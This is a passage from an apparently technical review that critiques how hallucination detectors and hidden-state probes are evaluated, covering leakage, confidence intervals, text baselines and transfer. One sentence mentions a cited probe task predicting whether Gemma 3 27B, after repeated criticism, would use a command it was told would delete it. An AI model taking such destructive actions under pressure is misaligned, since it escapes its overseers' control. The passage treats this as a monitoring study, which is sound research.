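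This establishes that the scores and labels are associated, but not that the probe separates the claims better than a random direction would. At the same layer, 95% of random directions in the hidden-state space had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91. For samples of this size, the chance formula gives a range of only about 0.41 to 0.59. The formula assumes that the scores are unrelated to the labels, but the two groups of claims probably differ in so many ways that even a random direction picks up some of the difference. After correction for the number of layers, the probe beat random directions only at the last layer, and only with two of Yen's three methods of drawing them.

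Shuffling individual labels also misses leaks from repeated questions, because near-copies no longer share a label, so an audit needs several checks. In *The Detectability Gap* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, performance fell to chance with shuffled labels and stayed within 0.06 of chance with random features. The researchers also looked for duplicates and made sure that no probe scored a prompt it had been trained on.

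### Intervals

A bootstrap interval estimates how much the AUROC would change with a different test set of the same size. The researcher draws test examples with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, recalculates the AUROC, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the probe stays fixed, as in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's version, the interval leaves out variation from training on different examples. It also can't correct for leakage between the training and test data or for choosing the best layer on the test set.

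When examples come in groups, the researcher should resample whole groups. Suppose a test set has 200 questions with ten answers each. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 answers contain about as much information as 360 independent ones, and a bootstrap that resamples individual answers would give an interval less than half as wide as it should be. Resampling whole groups made little difference in Yen's data, because 67 positive examples came from 63 people.

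An interval that is too narrow for the size of the test set can reveal a problem. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an AUROC of 0.915 for their probe on HaluBench, with an interval of 0.889 to 0.938. That is about the width expected from all 500 responses, but the 100 test responses that their split should leave would give roughly 0.86 to 0.97. They also call three probes statistically indistinguishable on TruthfulQA because their intervals overlap. Overlap doesn't settle this, because all three probes scored the same answers and their errors are probably correlated. It would be better to calculate the difference between two probes in each bootstrap sample and report an interval for that difference.

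Another common mistake is to treat the spread between folds as a confidence interval. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three-quarters of their examples, so the five results aren't independent. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani's *Cross-validation* (2021) showed a closely related problem with intervals based on the spread of individual prediction errors. In a simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate.

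Repeating cross-validation with new random splits can make the problem worse. In *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, More and Pawar (2026) used five folds repeated ten times to compare attention-based features with output entropy and probability. On 254 mathematics problems, the attention features raised the AUROC by 0.076, with an interval of 0.057 to 0.095 and a $p$-value of about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. These figures appear to treat the 50 folds as independent evidence, in which case more repeats would narrow the interval further without adding any test problems. If about half the answers were wrong and the two detectors' errors had a correlation of 0.5, an interval based on 254 problems would run from about 0.005 to 0.15. The gain may be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the $p$-value suggests.

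Bates and colleagues propose estimating the missing variation with extra rounds of cross-validation. This method is also called nested cross-validation, although it is meant to widen the interval rather than to choose settings. *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (2024) confirmed that its intervals are more reliable than the usual ones, but found them variable and too cautious in small samples.

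### Leaks that raise the score

A leak gives the classifier, or the person tuning it, information that won't be available for new responses. These four are easy to introduce by accident:

| Leak | Why the score rises | How it shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to one question in both training and test data | The probe recognises the question | The AUROC drops when whole questions stay together |
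| Scaling fitted on all the data | Test responses influence the features | A response's score depends on which other responses are in the test set |
| Threshold tuned on the test set | The cut-off suits chance patterns in that sample | Accuracy or F1 drops on fresh data drawn the same way, but the AUROC does not |
| Label tied to the source of the data | The probe recognises the source | The AUROC is high overall but near 0.5 within each source |

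Fitting the scaling on all the data usually has a small effect, because it uses only the averages and spreads of the features, not the labels. Preprocessing that uses the labels can bias the error estimate far more. Varma and Simon cite earlier work in which researchers used a whole dataset to choose the genes that best separated the classes before cross-validating. The estimated error was close to zero even when the classes didn't differ. The same mistake with hidden states is to calculate the mean difference, or a set of promising directions, from all the responses. Lee and colleagues avoided it by estimating the mean difference within each training fold.

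Aiersilan's results show how tuning a threshold on the evaluation data can inflate accuracy. One detector, which samples several answers and measures how much their hidden states vary, had an AUROC of 0.433 on TruthfulQA with Llama, worse than guessing. Its accuracy was still 0.528 because Aiersilan used the threshold that worked best on the same data. With balanced classes, the best threshold always gives an accuracy of at least 0.5, since flagging every answer achieves that. The probes used a fixed threshold, so the tuning favoured the methods that the probes outperformed.

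A detector can score well by identifying only an answer's source. Suppose a dataset combines two equally large collections, one with 80% hallucinated answers and the other with 20%. A detector that identifies only the collection would have an AUROC of 0.80 overall but 0.50 within each collection. Yen found an extreme case when comparing claims that contradict a biography with claims that add unsupported detail. Of the 158 claims that added detail, 157 came from vaguely worded biographies, while 62 of the 67 contradictions came from biographies with an altered year. A probe could separate the two kinds of claim by detecting the kind of biography, so Yen rejected the comparison as evidence that the probe responds specifically to contradiction.

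### New examples drawn the same way

Done properly, cross-validation estimates how well a detector will perform on new examples from the same process, meaning the same language model, prompts, decoding settings, mix of sources and labelling rule. It doesn't quite measure the performance of the final probe, though. Bates and colleagues proved for ordinary linear regression that cross-validation estimates average performance across possible training sets better than it estimates the performance of the one fitted model. Anyone relying on a particular probe should also test it on a fresh sample.

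Cross-validation can't reveal flaws that all the folds share, such as a labelling model's bias against hedged answers or a clue in the wording of a benchmark's wrong answers. It also can't show how well the probe would work on a different dataset, or what share of its alarms would be correct where hallucinations are rare.

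## Testing whether the detector reads the model or only the text

Suppose a benchmark's designers take the true answers from a reference list and ask a language model to write the false ones. If 90% of the false answers but only 20% of the true ones are full sentences, the rule "flag full sentences" has an AUROC of 0.85. A probe can learn this rule because hidden states encode the words, length and style of a text.

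The standard control is a text-only baseline, a detector that gets the words but no probabilities or hidden states. If the baseline scores as high as the probe, the experiment gives no evidence that the internal signals add anything. But the baseline has to be good, because a poor text classifier makes any probe look informative.

### PARALLAX

Hussain and Kantarcioglu built PARALLAX to measure how much of the field's reported progress comes from such clues. They ran 22 detection methods on six corpora with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of those methods on 11 other models. Four of the corpora supply ready-made answers, and according to the paper, their prompts contain both a true answer and a false one. The researchers classify the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as live generation.

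The text-only control, TXTEMB, weights each word in an answer by TF-IDF, which is higher for words that are frequent in that answer and rare elsewhere. It then measures the cosine similarity between the false answer's weights and the reference answer's. The table gives AUROCs for the control and nine of the methods.

| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
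| Text control (TXTEMB) | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
| Change in hidden state across the answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| HaMI (trained on several samples) | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| PRISM (adds a prompt about truth) | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
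| Variance of hidden states over ten samples | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Classifier on logprob statistics | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Mean logprob | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

On HaluEval, the control scores higher than DRIFT, the probe on differences between layers. This fits Hussain and Kantarcioglu's explanation that wording caused most of DRIFT's drop from 0.96 to 0.62 on live answers. But ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers deliberately, while Llama's errors in the live run are accidental and may be harder to detect whatever their wording.

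The control's score of 0.98 also doesn't show that false answers have a recognisable style, because the control has access to the reference answer. If a true answer matches the reference word for word, its similarity is exactly 1, and almost any false answer scores lower. A model that sees both answers in its prompt could make the same comparison. The printed formula compares only the false answer with the reference, which would give both answers to a question the same score, so the code presumably compares each answer separately.

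Most methods didn't benefit from the clue. Only six of the 22 exceeded an AUROC of 0.70 on HaluEval, and SAPLMA, a trained probe, scored 0.54. On the legal corpus, the control reached 0.89 and DRIFT only 0.53. A high control score therefore shows that a detector could have relied on wording in that corpus, but doesn't prove that it did. The paper also reports that the control explains 81% of the variance in the methods' AUROCs on these four corpora. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because the control has only one score per corpus and so can't explain why the methods range from 0.43 to 1.00 on HaluEval alone.

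The best evidence of a signal beyond the wording comes from HaluBench, where DRIFT and SAPLMA reach 0.91 and the control reaches 0.77. A classifier trained on the words might still do better than the control. The 0.77 also contradicts the paper's statement that the control is at chance on live corpora, and nothing in the table supports that statement, because RAGTruth has no control score. HaluBench's labels appear to belong to one fixed set of answers used for all 12 models. If so, most of the models were tested on answers they hadn't written.

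The RAGTruth results also differ between the text and the table. In the text, every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57, but in the table PRISM scores 0.39 and the variance method 0.78. With 31 hallucinated and 69 accurate test responses, 0.78 is more than four standard errors above chance. If 0.78 is correct, the claim that no method works on RAGTruth is wrong. If it is a misprint, other entries may be wrong too, since DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another.

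Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained DRIFT on each corpus and tested it on the other five. Of the 30 AUROCs, 25 were between 0.45 and 0.60. The highest was 0.725, from HaluEval to HaluBench. They describe this as transfer within one regime, although they class HaluEval as supplied text and HaluBench as live generation. Probes trained on MedHallu, the legal corpus and RAGTruth scored only 0.31 to 0.35 on HaluBench. Scores this far below chance suggest that the features these probes had learned to associate with wrong answers were associated with right answers in HaluBench. This would happen if, say, longer answers were usually wrong in the training corpus and right in HaluBench. For DRIFT trained and tested on the same corpus, the same table gives 0.80 on HaluBench instead of 0.91, and 0.64 on HaluEval instead of 0.96.

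### Why PARALLAX and HALT disagree about log-probabilities

In PARALLAX, the mean logprob of a response is nearly useless, yet HALT, the recurrent network that processes logprobs token by token, reached an AUROC of 0.72 on its own benchmark, HUB. Both studies include RAGTruth, so it is the best benchmark for examining the conflict. Rathmayr and colleagues' results on RAGTruth give some context.

| Study | Detector | Training responses | AUROC on RAGTruth |
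|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Mean logprob | None | 0.52 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Classifier on logprob statistics | About 400 | 0.52 |
| Shapiro and colleagues | Perplexity | None | 0.63 |
| Shapiro and colleagues | HALT | About 60,000, from several datasets | 0.71 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | Response length | None | 0.66 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | Probe on an observer model | 15,090 | 0.88–0.89 |

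The amount of training data probably explains part of the gap between the trained detectors. Rathmayr and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80 when they cross-validated their probes on 5,000 responses, and 0.88 to 0.89 after training on all 15,090. However, the final version also used a better method to prevent overfitting. HALT's features are also richer than those of the PARALLAX classifier, which receives only a few summary statistics per response, such as the mean, minimum and slope.

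But neither training nor features can explain the gap between 0.52 and 0.63, because mean logprob and perplexity need no training and rank responses identically. The responses or the model that processed them must differ. PARALLAX tested on 100 responses from a subset of 500, which gives a standard error of about 0.06, so chance could account for much of the gap. It also used a 70-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits, whereas Shapiro and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model. HALT's scores come from replayed text, and PARALLAX's almost certainly do too, so replay is unlikely to explain the gap.

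Response length is another reason for caution about PARALLAX's result. Length alone scores higher on the full RAGTruth test set than all but one of the 22 methods do in PARALLAX, and a hidden-state probe could probably have picked up some of that signal. Length scores 0.71 on question answering but about 0.5 on summaries, so a subset made up mostly of summaries would hide the effect.

Like PARALLAX, *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) found little signal in the logprobs. Output probability and entropy could not reliably separate correct from incorrect claims in long answers. Obeso and colleagues, however, got 0.76 from perplexity on long answers. On RAGTruth, logprobs seem to carry a modest signal, with an AUROC somewhere between 0.6 and 0.7.

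That signal is weaker than the one in the text. LettuceDetect, a text-only network with 150 million parameters, reached 0.83 in tests by Shapiro and colleagues and 0.84 in tests by Rathmayr and colleagues.

On HUB as a whole, however, Shapiro and colleagues found that HALT outperformed a text classifier trained on the same data, with a macro-F1 of 0.670 compared with 0.619. On algorithmic problems, which were absent from training, HALT led by 34 points. But the text classifier may be a weak baseline. On data-to-text responses it scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for HALT and 0.83 for LettuceDetect, which has the same architecture as the classifier but was trained only on RAGTruth. HUB's logprobs also come from running an 8-billion-parameter model over existing text, so they contain only what that model can compute from the words. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of using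 probabilities from the benefit of using a larger model to read the text.

### Length and word-overlap labels

Labels can build a text clue into a benchmark even when the model generates every answer live. ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure that many detection studies used for labelling, shows how. Suppose the reference answer is "Hartford" and the model's answer has $n$ words, one of which is "Hartford". The precision is $1/n$ and the recall is 1, so the score is

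$$\frac{2 \times \frac{1}{n} \times 1}{\frac{1}{n} + 1} = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

With the common cut-off of 0.3, any answer of six or more words counts as a hallucination. The correct answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" scores 0.29 and fails. A detector that measures only length will therefore look good, and so will any detector whose score happens to rise with length.

*The Illusion of Progress* found both effects. Replacing ROUGE labels with a model judge's labels cut the AUROC of perplexity from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral 7B on one question-answering benchmark. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score. Relative to the starting score, the drop is 31%, and the eRank drops of 30.6% and 36.4% mentioned earlier become 23% and 27%. The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information. Under ROUGE labels, the AUROC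 on the same benchmark rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four.

Even with better labels, answer length still helps predict errors, because wrong answers tend to be longer. The table gives average AUROCs over three question-answering benchmarks, using the model judge's labels. Eigenscore measures how spread out the hidden states of several sampled answers are.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
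|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of the sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

For Mistral, counting the tokens in one answer works as well as Eigenscore, whose correlation with length is 0.89. Length can be a legitimate clue if wrong answers are longer in practice, but measuring it doesn't require hidden states. Comparing only responses of similar length tests how much a detector relies on length. When Rathmayr and colleagues did this on RAGTruth, their best probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881, so length accounts for little of its performance.

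### Word frequencies against probes

A trained word-frequency classifier is a harder baseline to beat than length. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared such a classifier with three kinds of probe on tasks that involved chains of thought rather than hallucination. One task was to predict whether Qwen3 32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Another was to predict whether Gemma 3 27B, after repeated criticism, would use a command it had been told would delete it.

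The word-frequency classifier was a logistic regression on TF-IDF weights. Across seven main tasks, it was among the best methods on new kinds of data, along with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, though no method was best on every task. For the stopping task, the researchers removed easy clues from the test data by balancing positive and negative examples within each 500-token band of length and for each prompt, so a classifier couldn't succeed by predicting from length alone that a chain was nearly finished.

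They also asked GPT-5.2 to read the same chains. On the stopping task, it did worse than chance on new kinds of data, while all the probes had AUROCs above 0.90. Its main problem was that it predicted too often that the model was about to stop, including for 93% of examples in one version. A researcher who used only GPT-5.2 as the text baseline might have concluded that the hidden states contained information missing from the text. Classifying text without training examples is a different task from classifying it with them, so a probe's text-only baseline should be trained on the same labels as the probe.

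The baseline text classifier also needs the same text as the probe. If a researcher omits the start of a chain from the classifier's input but records hidden states from later tokens, those states still contain information about the omitted part. The probe would then outperform the classifier because it had information about more of the text.

### Changing the answer and keeping the reasoning

If a detector is meant to evaluate reasoning, a researcher can test whether it does by editing the text. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) defines two such edits. Suppose a problem's answer is 12, and a flawed chain of reasoning ends with "Final Answer: 15". FORCE changes the 15 to 12, and REMOVE deletes the line. The reasoning is still flawed after either edit, so the response keeps its original label. A detector that evaluates the reasoning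 should still rank the response below one with sound reasoning, but a detector that relies on the final answer will lose the information it used.

They applied the edits to ten sampled responses per problem, using five models and four benchmarks. The table shows AUROCs for Gemma 3 27B, with FORCE first and REMOVE second.

| Detector | BBH-Tracking | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match between answers | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.55 |
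| Semantic entropy, rescaled | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.61 |
| Contradiction between samples | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
| RACE | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.24 / 0.59 | 0.37 / 0.70 |
| TRACT | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.80 |

The first two detectors score 0.50 under FORCE because every sample now has the same answer. RACE combines several checks on the reasoning and the answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it ranks flawed reasoning above sound reasoning most of the time once the answers are all correct. The contradiction detector's score barely changes between the two edits, so not every detector is sensitive to the final answer.

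TRACT, the researchers' own detector, uses only surface features of the text, such as whether hedging increases, how step lengths vary and whether the samples converge on the same vocabulary. It ignores answer announcements by design, so its stability under these edits is expected. Its AUROC under FORCE ranged from 0.45 to 0.84 across all the models and benchmarks, so these features sometimes predict errors well, and a hidden-state probe could be detecting them too.

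REMOVE is a weaker test than it sounds because the result may appear several times in a flawed chain before it is announced, and deleting the announcement leaves the earlier statements in place. This may be why semantic entropy reaches 0.80 for another model on MATH-500 after the deletion. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe both edits as necessary checks that don't prove a detector verifies the reasoning.

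They tested only detectors that work from text, but the same edits could be used to test probes. A researcher would run the edited response back through the model, record the new hidden states and score them again. The score of a probe trained on exact answer tokens should change under FORCE, since the probe is meant to assess the answer. That change would count against the probe only if its developers claimed that it evaluates the reasoning.

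### Probes on a model that didn't write the text

Another way to test whether a probe depends on the internal state of the model that wrote the text is to apply the probe to a different model as it reads that text. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) reported early on that probes could detect hallucinations in text from a different model. Later studies built detectors on this finding, using observer models like those of Rathmayr and colleagues.

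O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, used Gemma 2 models as observers of text written by OpenAI models. Each example was a news article or story opening followed by a continuation that either agreed with it or didn't. A linear probe at the final full stop had an F1 of 0.99 on one set of news summaries and 0.97 on another, about 15 points above a word-overlap baseline. However, the researchers used different prompts to produce the faithful and false continuations, which could have given them different styles. They did not include a baseline classifier trained on the words, which could have revealed such a difference.

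Their story dataset, ContraTales, is harder because the false endings are logical contradictions, such as a bald character going for a haircut. The probe's F1 was 0.75 in the main comparison and 0.84 with the largest observer. Word overlap scored 0.66, about the same as flagging every ending would if half were false. The probe therefore detects something that word overlap misses, although its lead in the main comparison is modest.

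The larger version of LettuceDetect is a stronger text-only baseline for Rathmayr and colleagues' probes. On RAGTruth, it had an AUROC of 0.864 and their best observer probe had 0.894, a lead of 0.030 (95% interval 0.015 to 0.045). Averaging the two detectors' scores raised the AUROC to 0.924, so each detector captures something the other misses. These AUROCs partly reflect differences between the six models that wrote the responses, whose hallucination rates range from 9% to 56%. When calculated separately for each model and then averaged, the AUROCs were 0.857 for the probe and 0.826 for LettuceDetect.

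The observer probe also worked on writers it hadn't been trained on, so it hadn't just memorised how each of the six models writes. When the researchers left one writer out of the training data, the AUROC on that writer's responses changed by no more than about 0.02 on average, even when they also kept the test prompts out of training.

Unlike the work above, *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) compares the observer with the writer, testing how well each finds the first token of each hallucination. These tokens are rare, so the paper measures performance by the area under the precision–recall curve. Guessing would score only the share of positive tokens, which is 0.005 for responses from Mistral 7B.

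| Classifier | Mistral 7B's own states | SmolLM2 1.7B as observer |
|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with rules for valid label sequences | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| Same, with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with the same rules | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The smaller observer has the highest score, and it leads with three of the five classifiers. But the test set contains only 57 hallucination onsets, and each figure comes from a single training run, so a gap of 0.02 could be noise. The gap was larger on responses from SmolLM2, which have 265 onsets. Gemma 2 2B scored 0.471 as an observer, compared with 0.362 for SmolLM2's own states. Gemma is the more capable model, so this gap may reflect reading ability more than who wrote the text. Gupta and Buscaldi didn't include a classifier trained on the words alone.

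### What "the model knows" would require

The observer results weaken a claim that papers in this field often make, that a successful probe is evidence that a model knows when it is wrong. The signal could instead come from a careful reading of the text.

These results don't show that the writer lacks the information. The writer also processes the source and its own earlier words as it generates, so it could represent the same mismatch that an observer does. An observer can't copy the writer's training, including which facts it learned well. This should matter little on RAGTruth, where a reader can check a response against the source, and more for questions answered from memory. Even there, the part of the signal specific to the writer may be small, since Kadavath and colleagues and Obeso and colleagues found modest differences between models.

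Rathmayr and colleagues offer a different argument for hidden knowledge. When they asked the four observer models directly whether a response contained unsupported material, the AUROCs were between 0.418 and 0.728, far below the probes' 0.879 to 0.894. The gap could mean that the models' hidden states contain information that their answers leave out, but it could also arise because the probes were trained on 15,090 labelled responses, while the models got one untuned prompt with no examples. The lowest score, from Llama 3.1 8B, was below chance, which suggests that the prompt worked badly for some models. A fairer test would train the models' direct answers on the same labels.

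A direct test of writer-specific knowledge would train three detectors on the same live responses and labels: a probe on the model that wrote the responses, a probe on an equally capable model that reads them, and a text classifier. Only the margin by which the writer's probe outperformed the other two would count as evidence of writer-specific information.

### A checklist of controls

1. Train a text-only classifier on the same labels, splits and text as the probe, and tune it with the same care.
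2. Report the AUROC of response length alone, and the probe's AUROC among responses of similar length.
3. Report results separately for each task, data source and writing model.
4. Have a person check a sample of the labels, especially for long but correct answers.
5. Test on answers that the measured model generated itself, and state which results come from replayed text.
6. If the detector is meant to evaluate reasoning, replace and remove the final answer and score the response again.
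7. Before attributing a signal to the writer's internal state, run the same kind of probe on an observer model.

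## Where detectors transfer and which errors they miss

A researcher can apply all of these controls within a single benchmark, but people who use a detector will also apply it to questions, tasks, languages and models absent from its training data.

| What changes | Example | Can the trained detector still run? |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset, with the same task | From trivia questions to science questions | Yes |
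| Task | From short questions to summaries | Yes |
| Language | From English to Arabic | Yes, but the features may have a different scale |
| Language model | From Llama to Qwen | Usually not, if it uses hidden states |

A hidden-state probe has to be retrained for each new model because it has one weight per entry of a particular model's vector. Vectors often differ in length between models, and even when the lengths match, the same entry has no shared meaning. Detectors based on logprobs can run on any model that supplies them, though HALT did much worse on Qwen's logprobs than on Llama's.

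One workaround is to feed the new model's text to the original model and probe the original model instead. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, found that probes on such a surrogate could be competitive with probes on the model that wrote the text, but the results varied with the pair of models and the features.

### A benchmark that rewards recognising the task

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) began with ReDeEP, then a leading detector of answers that depart from a supplied document. ReDeEP's warning signs are little attention to the document and large changes to the hidden state by the feed-forward networks.

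On RAGTruth, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.73 for Llama 2 7B across the whole test set but no more than 0.64 on any single task. The difference comes from the mix of tasks. About 82% of the data-to-text responses, which describe a business from structured data, contain hallucinations, compared with about 34% of the summaries and answers to questions. A rule that flags every data-to-text response and no others has an AUROC of 0.71. A probe could easily learn this rule because the data-to-text prompts contain a distinctive data format, which a logistic regression on one hidden state recognised perfectly.

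The table compares ReDeEP with simpler classifiers and with a classifier that uses features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The last column gives results for detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested on Llama's answers to reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD.

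| AUROC, Llama 2 7B | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries | All RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

No elaborate method clearly beats logistic regression, and none works on SQuAD. Transfer between RAGTruth's own tasks was also poor, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 for logistic regression. ReDeEP has no trained weights, but its settings need tuning. On Dolly, another benchmark with supplied documents, it scored 0.62 for Llama 3 8B with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth. These results fit the weak transfer between corpora in PARALLAX.

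Some of these figures probably understate how well the detectors transfer. The published precision and recall imply that the sparse autoencoder classifier's AUROCs were computed from its yes-or-no decisions, not its scores, and the same seems true of the logistic regression. In all six tests of transfer between RAGTruth tasks, the sparse autoencoder classifier flagged every response or all but one. That produces an AUROC of about 0.5 even if the scores still rank hallucinations above accurate responses. If they do, a few labeled responses from the new task would be enough to correct the threshold.

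SAPLMA's figures don't have this problem. Its AUROC averaged 0.55 on a RAGTruth task it wasn't trained on and 0.56 on the task it was trained on. Both are close to the chance level of 0.5, so it had little performance to lose. Higher scores are possible on RAGTruth, since Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.88 or more with more training data and pooling over tokens.

### Which features hold up

Srey and colleagues separate the factors that other studies change together. They trained linear probes on 19 kinds of features from five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The seven benchmarks fall into three tasks by response format: short answers, yes-or-no answers and multiple choice. The table shows some of the features. The first AUROC column averages all five models, while the other two cover only Qwen3 8B, so small differences between columns mean little.

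| Feature | Familiar data | New dataset, same task | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Last token's hidden state, final layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback Ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal Variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Covariance determinant | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Entropy | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The Lookback Ratio compares the average attention that each head gives to a prompt token, $A_{\text{prompt}}$, with the average it gives to a generated token, $A_{\text{gen}}$:

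$$R = \frac{A_{\text{prompt}}}{A_{\text{prompt}} + A_{\text{gen}}}$$

If a head gives an attention weight of 0.03 to the average prompt token and 0.01 to the average generated token, the ratio is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. This ratio works as well as hidden states when the task stays the same, but not when the task changes, possibly because a multiple-choice prompt has a different layout from a trivia question, which would shift attention whether or not the answer is right.

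Internal Variance, which holds up best on new tasks, consists of entropy and two measures of how much the hidden state varies across layers. One of these is circular variance. If $u_l$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ rescaled to length 1, and there are $n$ such states, then

$$V = 1 - \Big\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_l u_l \Big\rVert$$

The circular variance of the earlier path through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) is 0.20. It would be 0 if all the states pointed the same way. The other measure, the covariance determinant, summarises how the layers' states vary together.

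The covariance determinant's scores call for caution because they are near chance on familiar data and better on new tasks, which makes no sense if the probe is learning something useful from its training data. A linear probe on a single number can only learn a sign, meaning whether high values indicate good or bad answers, so its AUROC on a given test set is either $A$ or $1-A$. Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders. The scores may be higher on new tasks only because the sign happened to be right more often. For entropy, the sign was apparently wrong more often than right.

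Internal Variance uses only three numbers, so its lead could also be fragile. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, hidden states and attention again lost most of their advantage on new tasks, but the ranking of the features changed substantially.

More complex classifiers helped some weak features on familiar data but generally made transfer worse. More labels helped, but most of the gain came early, and 128 to 256 labeled examples were enough for useful performance on short answers. On RAGTruth's longer responses, Rathmayr and colleagues' probes seemed to benefit from thousands of examples.

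Extra labels also help less when they come from a different domain than the claims being tested. In another experiment, Srey and colleagues split Qwen3 8B's long answers into single factual claims and trained probes on claims from biographies. Going from 64 to 256 labels raised the AUROC on biographies from 0.65 to 0.78. On eight other sets of claims, about subjects such as books, cities and films, the average AUROC rose only from 0.58 to 0.62. Token entropy, which needs no training, scored 0.68 on those eight sets.

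The training biographies differed from the other data in more than domain. A language model checked their claims against reference documents but judged the other claims without any. Only 33% of the training claims were correct, compared with 67% to 89% of the others. Probes trained on the seven short benchmarks were among the better methods on Qwen's claims, but on Gemma's and Llama's claims, measures that need no training were often as good or better.

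### From English to Arabic

Alansari and colleagues tested their CrossHallu detector on six models that handle both English and Arabic. They used 772 questions from TruthfulQA, the same questions in Arabic, and HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. The table gives the mean AUROC over the six models, with the range in brackets.

| Trained on | Tested on English TruthfulQA | Tested on Arabic TruthfulQA | Tested on HalluScore |
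|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | 0.72 (0.67–0.83) | 0.63 (0.43–0.78) | 0.65 (0.58–0.76) |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.58 (0.44–0.66) | 0.75 (0.65–0.79) | 0.70 (0.55–0.86) |
| HalluScore | 0.59 (0.51–0.65) | 0.68 (0.44–0.74) | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) |

On the Arabic version of TruthfulQA, training an error detector on different questions in Arabic worked better on average than training it on the same questions in English. Changing the language therefore seems to hurt detection more than changing the questions, but results varied widely between models. Detection for Phi-4-mini was no worse going from English to Arabic (0.78 either way), while detection for SILMA, a model optimised for Arabic, fell below chance in both directions.

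The paper attributes good transfer to multilingual training. This explanation fits Phi-4-mini, but it fits Aya, another multilingual model, less well. Aya's English-trained detector scored 0.73 on Arabic, but its Arabic-trained detector scored only 0.57 on English, compared with 0.83 for the English-trained one.

The results in the HalluScore column are uncertain. Phi-4-mini's F1 score implies that only about nine of its 206 test answers were accurate, so the AUROC of a detector performing at chance would have a standard error of roughly 0.10. Phi-4-mini's AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.72 when the training data changed from HalluScore to Arabic TruthfulQA, but this could easily be noise.

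Arabic token probabilities are systematically lower and more spread out, so Alansari and colleagues rescale the features in each language separately to follow the same bell curve. This requires no labels from the new language, but it does require a collection of responses in that language before the detector can score any of them.

### One truth signal or several

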